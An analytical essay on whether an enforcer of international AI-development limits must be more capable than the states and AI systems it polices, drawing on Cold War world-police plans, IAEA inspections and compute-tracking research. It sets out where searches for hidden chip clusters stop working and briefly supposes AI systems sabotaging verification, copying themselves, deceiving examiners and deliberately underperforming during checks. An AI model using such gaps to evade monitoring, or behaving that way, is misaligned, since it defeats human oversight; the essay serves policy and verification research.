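# Must an AI enforcer be more capable than the systems and states it polices?

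## The argument that an enforcer must outmatch every violator

In a limits agreement, states agree to forbid AI development beyond a stated point, for example by banning training runs above a set amount of computation. Most proposed agreements aim to prevent or postpone superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Any such agreement needs an enforcer to find violations and act to end them. The enforcer could be an inspectorate, a coalition of states, an AI system, or people and AI working together. A violator is a company, state or AI system that breaks the agreement.

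An AI enforcer weaker than the strongest violator would seem bound to lose to it. An enforcer at least as strong would be the most capable system in the world, and so perhaps the most dangerous, which is what the agreement was meant to prevent. But this argument doesn't distinguish between the enforcer's different jobs or between different kinds of strength, and whether it holds depends largely on those distinctions.

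No agreement to limit AI is in force, but by the end of 2026 company heads and governments were discussing limits in public. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post does not say where the first limit should sit, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails, which concern human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and public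 benefit, but none caps capability. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for laws to slow the most advanced development and for coordination with China, but he considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

### What a limit forbids, and why it counts computation

Proposed limits on AI usually cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing power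 of one Nvidia H100, a processor for AI data centres. The ban is strict enough to cover the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public in 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Algorithms and data also drive AI progress, but they can be copied in seconds with little trace, while chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* likens compute to uranium in nuclear arms control, because it is traceable, quantifiable and produced by a highly concentrated supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips.

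Chips are only partly like uranium. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but examining a chip doesn't show what it is being used for. The same processor can train a forbidden model at night and answer customers' questions during the day, so an enforcer that has counted every chip still has to find out what the chips are doing. Compute is also only a proxy for capability. Algorithms improve each year, so the same 10²⁴ FLOP can train a more capable model, which is why the MIRI draft restricts some research as well as hardware.

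OpenAI favours a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. This is an advantage once someone has access to the model, because perplexity measures the model itself rather than the chips, electricity and people used to build it. For hidden projects, an enforcer has no model to test and has to rely on measuring those inputs.

### Why an AI might do the enforcing

States are unlikely to accept limits on AI if they have to take each other's compliance on trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats verifying compliance as necessary for timely and effective enforcement, and adds that even after a serious scare, states might cooperate only if they can check on one another. Human inspectors could do some of this checking now. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that the technical tools are not ready,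 so a treaty today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Such a treaty could be enforced without AI, but it would stop the permitted uses of those data centres along with the forbidden ones.

One reason to want an AI enforcer is speed. Scher and Thiergart consider a world in which AI does much of the research on AI, so that decades of progress could happen in months. An inspectorate that met quarterly would be working from outdated information.

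Scale is another reason to think an enforcer must outmatch every violator. The most serious threat in the security planning that Scher and Thiergart draw on is a state operation equal to roughly 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They suggest that once AI reaches the level of human experts, a top-priority state operation might look more like 100,000 AIs at or above that level. No inspectorate could hire enough people to read what that many AIs would produce.

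The most interesting reason is neutrality. To test a model properly, an inspector may need direct access to its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to run repeated experiments and even retrain it. No state will give a rival's employees that access. Scher and Thiergart propose that rivals might jointly build an "evaluations bot" that both trust to run these tests without leaking secrets. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on why states fight wars that both sides would rather avoid, argues more broadly that states lack an enforcer that can detect and punish defection and can safely receive and verify private information. Citizens have such an enforcer in the state, which is why their contracts are credible.

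No one has yet shown that an AI enforcer would be neutral. *If you can't trust then verify* reports that in decades of arms-control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would hide something in it. An AI is harder to examine than a chip, and it also has to run on chips that someone could have tampered with.

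*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build enforcement into their own AI agents, which would follow orders unless an order would breach a designated treaty. This is meant to ease three obstacles to agreement: intrusive monitoring, the exploitation of loopholes, and doubt about whether states will remain bound by their promises. An agent can refuse an order without being able to overpower its owner, but the approach depends on the owner not replacing it with one that obeys.

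The most extreme kind of enforcer is a single powerful AI that polices all the others, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called an "AI Nanny". Scher and Thiergart include a version in one of their hypothetical futures, where a superhuman AI sets up a global monitoring regime against misaligned systems (those whose goals differ from what their makers intended). The argument is mainly about this kind of enforcer, though people often apply the same reasoning to more modest ones.

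### The four tasks of an enforcer

Enforcement involves more than one job, and the first is finding hidden activity, like an undeclared cluster of chips. The evidence is mostly mundane, such as sales records, power use, satellite pictures and tips from employees.

Checking declared activity is a separate task, in which the enforcer knows where the chips are and must determine whether the owner's account of their use is true. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) begin by turning broad aims into checkable claims, such as what share of its chips a company devotes to making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have each company log all its computing in GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour), with details such as the type of work and the model involved. In their illustration, a company that slows down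 cuts the share for capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent. They concede that a plain log would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that further auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

The next task is stopping a violation, which can involve anything from a warning letter to an air strike. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement starts with sanctions and asset restrictions, and recognises a right to narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail.

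Last, the enforcer has to survive attacks on itself. A violator that cannot hide may instead try to blind or disable the enforcer by feeding it false data, hacking it, corrupting the people who run it or destroying the machines it runs on. An attack can also come from within. Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI assigned to secure a verification regime might sabotage it.

### Kinds of capability

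Capability here means what an actor can get done, which depends on intelligence, skill, computing power, information, access and physical force. This is broader than the everyday sense in which one AI model is "more capable" than another, and the difference matters to the argument.

When people compare the capability of AI systems, they usually mean general intelligence, the ability to take on most intellectual tasks. A narrow AI is poor or useless outside one kind of task, but it may beat any general system at that task, as chess programs have for years. Skill at one task should therefore be considered separately from general intelligence. So should computing power, because a million copies of a modest model can read more shipping records than ten copies of a brilliant one.

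The remaining kinds of capability depend little on intelligence. An inspector with legal access to a building may learn in an afternoon what a gifted analyst outside could not work out in a year. Information from one whistleblower who knows an address can be more useful than a great deal of inference from electricity bills. Physical force determines whether a data centre that ought to close actually closes.

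Moving first is the easiest advantage to overlook. An enforcer that acts while a forbidden model is still in training faces people, buildings and half-trained software, but one that acts a month after training ends may face the finished model, even if the violator's plans and hardware are the same.

### The argument in numbered premises

With those distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows.

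1. An enforcer must succeed against the strongest violator, not the average one.
2. Success at the four tasks takes capability at least equal to the violator's.
3. So the enforcer must be the most capable system in existence.
4. The most capable system is the most dangerous one.
5. So enforcing the limit creates the kind of thing the limit was meant to prevent.

Premise 1 depends on how high the stakes are. Ordinary policing tolerates some unsolved crime, but if a single superintelligence could do irreversible harm, an agreement that stops ninety-nine projects and misses the hundredth has failed. Scher and Thiergart therefore plan for well-resourced states trying to defeat the checks rather than for careless companies. However, the word "strongest" could mean either the strongest actor that exists or the strongest one that would try, and a strong state that has signed the agreement and fears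 the penalties may not try.

Step 3 needs more than the two premises before it. Matching the strongest violator makes the enforcer the most capable system in existence only if no other system is more capable than that violator. While an agreement holds, nobody is supposed to exceed the limit, and an enforcer built at the limit would already match anyone who had complied. The step is strongest when somebody has already exceeded the limit, or when the enforcer must be prepared in advance for that possibility. In the second case, the enforcer needs an exemption from the limit it enforces.

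Premise 4 combines two fears. One is that the enforcer's own goals turn out to be wrong. The other is that it works as intended and gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all others. An enforcer could be safe in one respect and dangerous in the other. Step 5 follows from 3 and 4, provided that "capable" means the same thing throughout.

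### Two readings of premise 2

The meaning may well shift at premise 2, which can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, the enforcer must be at least as capable as the violator overall. On the narrow reading, it must match the violator only at the task that matters.

A chess arbiter can spot an illegal move by a grandmaster who would easily beat her, because the rules are public and she can see the board. If she suspects that he is getting his moves from a computer, she needs a strong chess program to judge that from the moves alone. She could instead search him for a phone, which requires authority but no skill at chess.

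The four tasks may differ in the same way. An enforcer might find hidden activity with records and sensors, because even a brilliant violator's chips draw power. But Scher and Thiergart note that a superintelligent AI might devise new ways to make advanced chips outside the supply chain that inspectors watch, and finding them could then depend on which side is more capable. When checking declared activity, the enforcer has legal access, but the system it examines may deliberately underperform. Stopping a violation can be as simple as cutting the power, if the violator's software is still in the building. Premise 2 seems most plausible for surviving an attack, since attackers and defenders of computer systems use much the same skills. Even there, the outcome depends on more than skill, because a defender may have better information or keep its vital machinery off the network.

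Premise 2 is true of a task if offsetting a given amount of violator capability takes at least as much enforcer capability. There is no reason to expect the ratio between the two to be the same for all four tasks.

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the enforcer has to manage every task, so premise 2 is a problem even if it holds for only one of them. Early success at one task could weaken this reply by removing the need for another. An enforcer that finds the laboratory in time never has to fight what the laboratory would have built. Dividing the tasks among different bodies could also weaken it. A narrow program could monitor chip sales while soldiers who understand nothing about AI control the weapons.

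The narrow reading also weakens the link to premise 4, which is about overall capability. A system could be the world's best at tracing smuggled chips without being the world's most dangerous. Anyone who uses the narrow reading to defend premise 2 therefore needs another argument for step 3.

### Three test cases

How capable an enforcer must be depends heavily on the violator, and three cases cover most of the range: a hidden laboratory with a secret cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a defecting state with a covert programme of 50,000, and a violator already running a finished AI system stronger than the enforcer.

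Simple arithmetic gives rough sizes for the first two. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. The table scales these figures up and includes the MIRI draft's allowance of 16 unmonitored chips for comparison.

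| | Unmonitored allowance | Hidden laboratory | Defecting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 16 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost of chips at 2025 prices | $500,000 | about $31 million | about $1.6 billion |
| Power draw | about 19 kilowatts | about 1.2 megawatts | about 60 megawatts |
| Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | about 5 years | about 29 days | about 14 hours |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | about 500 years | about 8 years | about 58 days |

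The times assume that the whole cluster works on a single run without interruption. They are only part of breakout time, which runs from when a violator decides to break the limit to when it has what the limit forbids. Buying chips, preparing a site and failed experiments lengthen breakout time. Chips already in place and better algorithms shorten it.

A rich company or a criminal group could build the hidden laboratory. It could exceed the MIRI draft's threshold in a month and reach the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about four. Its owners probably could not match a major state in money, force or intelligence-gathering, so the enforcer's difficulty is likely to be finding the laboratory.

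The defecting state has an army, a secret service and a legal system that it controls. It can refuse inspectors entry and spread its chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and ten such clusters would make up the whole programme. Even an enforcer that knows everything about the programme may be unable to stop it without risking a war. But until training ends, the violator is only as strong as a state, and other states have some experience of dealing with violators of that strength.

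The finished system can't be defined by a chip count, because a cap on training compute no longer constrains it once training is over, and running a model can take far fewer chips than training it. The violator may be a state that uses the AI, or the AI itself acting against everyone's instructions. The AI may be able to copy itself elsewhere, deceive the people who examine it and attack the enforcer directly. Of the three cases, this is the most favourable to the broad reading of premise 2, but it arises only if the enforcer has already missed its chance to act first.

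## How strong earlier plans made the police force for states

Governments faced a similar problem after 1945. If states gave up nuclear weapons, and perhaps their armies, the first to cheat might dominate the rest. Several American and British officials concluded that a disarmed world would need a police force stronger than any state.

The United States made this official policy in the State Department's *Freedom From War* (1961), a disarmament programme it put before the UN General Assembly. In the first of three stages, the United States and the Soviet Union would each cut their armed forces to 2.1 million men, and all states would stop producing nuclear material for weapons. In the second, states would make further cuts and set up a permanent UN Peace Force. In the third, they would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order, while the Peace Force grew until no state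 could challenge it militarily.

The programme divided the enforcer's work between an International Disarmament Organization, which would inspect, and the Peace Force, which would fight. The inspectors would have to verify that states had destroyed the arms they promised to destroy and had kept no others. The second task is much harder because it means searching for undeclared arms.

### From 25 bombs to a million soldiers

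The American political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield edited a special issue of *International Organization* on an international force. In his *Foreword*, Bloomfield (1963) traced the requirement for an unchallengeable force to an early 1960 statement by Christian Herter, the US Secretary of State. He called it limited world government under another name, and suspected that its sponsors had put it forward "without full comprehension of its implications". They had not worked out who would serve in the force, what it would do from day to day, or where to base it so that no state could seize it.

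The idea is older than Herter, though he may have been the first to make it Western policy. *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020) traces it through government archives back to the Second World War. In November 1945 Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota who had helped to negotiate the UN Charter, proposed a UN air force armed with 25 American atomic bombs, after which nobody would make any more. In 1956 John Foster Dulles, then Secretary of State, privately set a long-term goal of giving a Security Council without vetoes enough atomic weapons to outweigh any that a state had secretly kept. Two years later Duncan Sandys, the British defence minister, secretly proposed a world police force with "unquestioned military superiority" over the disarmed nations. He thought the force might have to make its nuclear weapons in its own factories, so that no state could get hold of them.

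The most detailed plan came from two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, in *World Peace through World Law* (1958). They proposed a standing force of at least 200,000 professionals and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. The force would keep nuclear weapons in reserve in case a state revealed a hidden arsenal during a crisis. To keep the force neutral, they would have limited each nation to 3 per cent of its members, chosen its five commanders from smaller powers, and kept its troops out of the twelve largest countries. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes this as a minimalist plan for world government, because the new authority would deal only with war and disarmament.

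Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, updated the plan with a larger force and no weapons of mass destruction. They estimated that 800,000 soldiers would cost about $150 billion a year.

| Plan | Police force | Its nuclear weapons | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stassen, 1945 | Five bomber and ten fighter squadrons | 25 bombs | Everything except nuclear weapons |
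| Stassen, 1956 | One air squadron from each of the three nuclear powers | Small bombs only | Everything, including the three nuclear arsenals |
| Sandys, 1958 | Size not stated | Kiloton weapons | Forces for internal security |
| Clark and Sohn, 1958 | At least 200,000, plus a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million | Some, in reserve | Forces for internal order |
| State Department, 1961 | Size left to negotiation | Left open | Non-nuclear forces for internal order |
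| Lopez-Claros and colleagues, 2020 | 600,000 to 1.2 million, plus a reserve of up to 2.4 million | None | Forces for internal order |

Stassen's 1956 plan is the exception. By then he was Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, and he wanted a force that was large compared with the armies of non-nuclear states but insignificant compared with the three nuclear powers. Each of those powers could also veto the use of the weapons it had supplied. Such a force might have deterred a small aggressor, but it was not meant to police the strongest states.

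### Arming the police or disarming everyone else

A police force can become stronger than the states it polices if they arm it or if they disarm themselves. Only arming it can make it stronger than today's powers. Clark and Sohn's force would have been the strongest army in the world because states would have disbanded their own. Even with every reservist called up, it would have been smaller than the 2.1 million men that the State Department would have allowed each superpower after the first stage of disarmament.

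The same is possible with AI. If states agreed on a limit below the best existing systems and dismantled everything above it, an enforcer slightly above the limit would be the most capable system in existence, as step 3 of the argument requires. It would still be less capable than some systems that people had already built and used. If the limit were set at or above the best existing systems, an enforcer that had to exceed it would be more capable than any system built before.

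An enforcer can still be dangerous when those it polices are disarmed. George Fielding Eliot, a retired American general, objected to Stassen's first plan because it would give about 5,000 men the power of life and death over everyone else. Twenty-five bombs would have been a trivial arsenal by 1960, when the United States had thousands, but overwhelming in a world with no others. A low limit therefore helps with the fear that an enforcer will have abilities nobody has dealt with before, but much less with the fear that nobody could resist whoever controls it.

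During the second stage of the American programme, the superpowers would still have had nuclear weapons, and the new Peace Force would have been weaker than either of them. A superpower that changed its mind could have stopped disarming. To manage this, the programme required inspectors to verify each stage before the next began, but verification would only have let the other states know when to stop too. The enforcer can't force states through the process meant to make it stronger than them, so they have to keep consenting until the end. The leading AI states would likewise have to give up their advantage while they were still stronger than the body that would later police them.

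The superpowers never settled how strong the force should be. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for disarmament that included a peace force, but Musto recounts that they did not specify its weapons. The following spring, Soviet diplomats accused the United States of planning to arm the force with nuclear weapons and so dominate other peoples. Arthur Dean, the American delegate, replied that it might need them if somebody had hidden or secretly built a bomb. Both dangers were real, since without nuclear weapons the force might lose to anyone who cheated, but whichever states controlled a nuclear-armed force might use it for their own ends. Baratta blames the failure of the talks on the insecurity and nationalism of the time, and thinks that the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War then turned people's attention away from disarmament.

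### Why superior force might not be enough

The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that even a superior force would work as its planners hoped. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) complained that people had given little thought to the weapons a world police authority would need. He suggested that it might share the weaknesses of the nuclear powers. An enemy could destroy it in a surprise attack, or might not believe its threats of massive retaliation. Its members might lack the resolve to take a terrible decision together, especially if a state broke the rules a little at a time.

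The problem of threats had come up as soon as Stassen published his first plan. Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, said he would rather face police with sidearms who could arrest him for making bombs than have UN planes threaten his whole city. A committee of Truman's officials reached a similar view in private, judging that atomic bombs were too destructive to use against small states and so had little value even as a threat. A force armed only with atomic bombs would have to either ignore an illegal laboratory or kill a great many people who had no part in it.

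Bloomfield made a wider version of this criticism in his article for the special issue, *International Force in a Disarming—but Revolutionary—World* (1963). He wrote that disarmament plans, like weapons of mass destruction, offer excessive solutions and neglect lesser conflicts, ambiguous enemies and local policing. The planners had prepared for a deliberate violation by a superpower, while the UN's actual forces were patrolling the Gaza Strip and trying to keep the Congo from breaking up. An AI enforcer designed only to defeat a superintelligence might be useless against a company that trained a model 20 per cent over the limit and claimed it was a mistake.

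Resolve depends partly on voting rules. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, told his cabinet in 1945 that a permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a small aggressor or itself. Clark and Sohn therefore wanted to abolish the veto. Abolishing it would remove a legal obstacle, but a majority might still be too frightened to vote for war against a large state.

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling warned that finding an ideal strategy for such a force would be difficult, as it already was for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. He also noted that political sensitivities kept NATO from acknowledging and planning for certain contingencies. A world force would probably have more trouble, because its planners would have to prepare for war against the states that paid them.

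*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), part of a study for the US disarmament agency, takes up Schelling's point that the force would need a strategy. States would argue over that strategy, because it would do much to shape world politics, and over where to base the force. Sohn had suggested islands that would be easy to defend, such as Malta, Iceland and Ceylon, whereas Schelling raised the option of basing it inside the large industrial countries. Troops stationed there could reach an illegal weapons plant quickly, but the host's forces could also surround them.

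The same study argues that a force beyond challenge could not depend on any state for facilities or supplies. The UN faced this problem at the time in the Congo, where its operation cost about $10 million a month. France and the Soviet Union refused to pay their shares, and the UN came close to bankruptcy even though its soldiers had not been defeated. An AI enforcer would be at least as dependent, because it would need chips, electricity and repairs, much of which would have to come from the states it policed.

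### What a disarmed state could rebuild

A police force that is stronger than every disarmed state today may not be in six months. Schelling argued in 1960 that arms races might be more violent when they start from a low level of arms, because cheating then brings a larger advantage. Ten hidden bombs could give a state a decisive advantage if no other state had any, but would hardly matter between two states with thousands each.

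Nearly fifty years later, Schelling applied this to proposals for abolishing nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he argued that the useful measure of a state's nuclear strength is a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and how soon. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It didn't really have one, he said, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States had needed about five years to build its first two atomic weapons. India, which had already built some, might need only a few weeks to make more.

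On this measure, destroying every warhead would leave several states as potential nuclear powers. They would still have the scientists and designs, and Schelling thought they would probably hide some of the material too, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer. He expected governments to keep plans for rapid rearmament and to prepare attacks on one another's nuclear facilities. In a crisis, the first state to rebuild a few weapons could use them to stop the others from catching up.

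In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply on the blog of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Bollfrass (2009) thought that Schelling had exaggerated what a few bombs can do. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but he thought wars end when armies are beaten. The American Civil War continued after Atlanta was burned and Richmond was captured, and ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. He therefore expected governments to weigh the disadvantages of rearming rather than rush into it. He also thought that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon, and that neither would have disarmed unless relations between them had improved.

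The last point is the weakest, because relations good enough to produce a treaty can worsen after states sign it. Bollfrass more usefully suggests that a disarmed world would have arranged a swift conventional response to violations. If that response comes early, the enforcer only has to defeat a state that is still trying to become a nuclear power.

Let V(t) be the violator's strength t days after it starts to rebuild. If the enforcer takes d days to notice and r more days to act, it must be able to overcome a strength of V(d + r), which may be far less than the strength the violator would eventually reach. A weaker enforcer can therefore compensate by acting quickly, as long as the violator's strength doesn't jump before the enforcer arrives.

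With AI, a defecting state's power may well jump when training ends. The state would need about 58 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An enforcer that took 30 days to notice the run and 20 more to act would intervene before the model was complete, but if it took 40 days to notice, it would be too late.

A data centre that a state is allowed to operate is the equivalent of Schelling's hidden rearmament plan. If the state expels the inspectors, it can start a forbidden run on the chips already there without building anything. An agreement that leaves states with large data centres therefore needs a faster enforcer than an agreement that makes them dismantle the chips.

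### An inspector without an army

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, is far weaker than the states it polices. It has no troops. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, take samples and install cameras. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, and states then decide what to do.

This was enough to catch North Korea. In 1992 the government told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and laboratory analysis indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea then refused them access to two sites where they suspected it had stored the waste, and in April 1993 the board reported it to the Security Council. A few inspectors with swabs had exposed a lie by a state with one of the largest armies in the world, but exposing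 it did not stop the programme. A deal with the United States froze plutonium production for some years but then collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

In Iraq, the agency missed a weapons programme for years. During the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad and accounted for the material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave them much greater powers to search. They succeeded because they had greater access, and information from a defector and foreign governments, not because they had become more intelligent.

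These cases are evidence against premise 2 when the task is finding and checking violations, since the agency needed neither military strength nor superior intelligence to catch a state that let it take samples. They provide less evidence about stopping violations, because the agency relies on states to use force, and in North Korea's case those states were unwilling to do so. The agency has also never had to police the strongest states, because the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons allows five countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to keep theirs.

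The dispute with Iran shows how little an inspector can do once a state stops cooperating. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites. The agency estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation in July, and at the start of 2026 inspectors still could not verify where that uranium was or how much had survived.

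Inspection without force had not made Iran comply, but it was still needed because bombs can wreck a known enrichment plant without revealing where the uranium has gone. An AI enforcer with overwhelming cyber or military power would have the same problem if its first strike ended its access and left copies of a model where it could not find them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The nuclear comparison is fairly good until a forbidden model is finished. Inspectors can look for chips and power supplies without being able to build the model themselves, and they can leave the use of force to somebody else.

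The comparison fails because a powerful AI, unlike a bomb, could help its owner outthink the inspector. If Iraq had completed ten nuclear weapons in 1990, it would have become much more dangerous to attack, but no better at forging records or guessing which building an inspector would ask to see. A violator with a powerful AI might get better at both, and could also use it to disguise chip purchases, look for gaps in the inspectors' sensors, break into their computers and design a better model. V(t) would then include the violator's skill at hiding as well as its ability to fight, so each day of delay could also make the next violation harder to find.

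Giving the UN Peace Force more bombs would not have improved inspections, which is one reason planners could keep inspectors and soldiers in separate bodies. A sufficiently capable AI, however, could do both jobs, and governments might be tempted to let it, especially if combining them saved days. That would recombine the powers that the State Department divided in 1961.

How much this matters depends on the violator. A hidden laboratory or a defecting state does not yet have a forbidden AI to help it, although it could use permitted systems to hide. The IAEA's experience is a reasonable guide to what a weak inspector can achieve against either. It offers very little guidance on policing a finished forbidden AI, because nuclear inspectors have never had to deal with a weapon that could deceive them.

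## Finding hidden AI development

Swabs allowed inspectors to catch North Korea because separating plutonium leaves residues that a laboratory can analyse without knowing how to build a bomb. Training an AI also leaves traces. It takes specialised chips, which need electricity and turn almost all of it into heat. An observer can count chips and measure heat without understanding the model being trained, so inspectors can detect a violator who is cleverer than they are.

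However, a violator can disguise these traces as those of a legal site, such as a hospital, cold store or ordinary data centre, and there are many of these. A weak enforcer's chances of finding the hidden site therefore depend on how many legal sites look like it and whether the enforcer can go inside to check.

### Three problems and a breaking point

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any place with enough computing power to break an agreement must be under control. An enforcer therefore has to steer every new chip into a monitored site, find the chips that owners have already hidden, and stop owners from misusing the chips it monitors.

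For each problem, Koopmanschap and Barten look for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computing below which a measure stops working. The computing needed to train a dangerous model falls over time, so a measure that works today may fail later even if nobody weakens it. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first, but the eight proposals they reviewed focus more on chips already being monitored.

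New chips are the easiest of the three problems because few companies can make them. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the memory those processors need. An enforcer could track each chip from the factory to its data centre and, in the worst case, halt production. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can now train a model together. A secret factory could not make leading AI chips today. If that changed, the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

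Tracking chips requires good records and very little cleverness. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China by the research group Epoch AI, cites press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The allegation that 50,000 chips are missing is unproven, but raising it required only a comparison of the two figures.

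Chips sold before anyone kept a register are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, and is 20 times the size of the defecting state's programme.

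### Where searching stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for physical searches at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Cooling is the most useful clue at that size. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. An analyst can therefore look for small buildings with cooling equipment more typical of large ones.

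Smaller sites lose this distinguishing feature, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show:

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling | What else looks like it | Detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus some factories and cryptocurrency mines | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Up to 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much harder |
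| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of business premises in the United States alone | No outward sign |

The evidence for this breaking point is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from a single public study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. In his sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses by one program can't establish what a determined search would miss, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish.

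The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If the owner conceals it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult and call the range very uncertain. Concealment might therefore make the largest site that escapes notice ten times as large. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives no number but similarly judges that inspections and satellite images would struggle against a hidden site with strong security.

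Enforcement could be harder than Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests. They consider only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles. They also do not address how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was policing its own companies.

### Checking registered chips

Once an owner has registered its chips, the enforcer can check a random sample. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a built-in rule that makes each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory. The owner would keep a record of how it trained each model. Inspectors would check the sampled chips for signs of tampering and test whether their fingerprints match the records. They wouldn't need to see every chip, because a large training run uses many chips and one incriminating fingerprint is enough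 to expose it.

Suppose that a forbidden run uses 1 per cent of the registered chips, and that inspecting any one of those chips exposes it. A single random check misses the run 99 per cent of the time. If the inspectors make 300 checks, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips the run uses, and hardly at all on the total number of chips. Three hundred checks work about as well on ten million chips as on 100,000 if the run uses the same share of them. If the run uses only 0.1 per cent, inspectors need about 3,000 checks. Shavit calculates that a violator would improve its chance of escape by less than 5 per cent by using fewer chips for longer, because those chips would go through more rounds of inspection.

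If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 5 per cent will have none when the inspectors arrive after a month. This lowers the chance of detecting a violation with 300 checks from 95 to 94 per cent.

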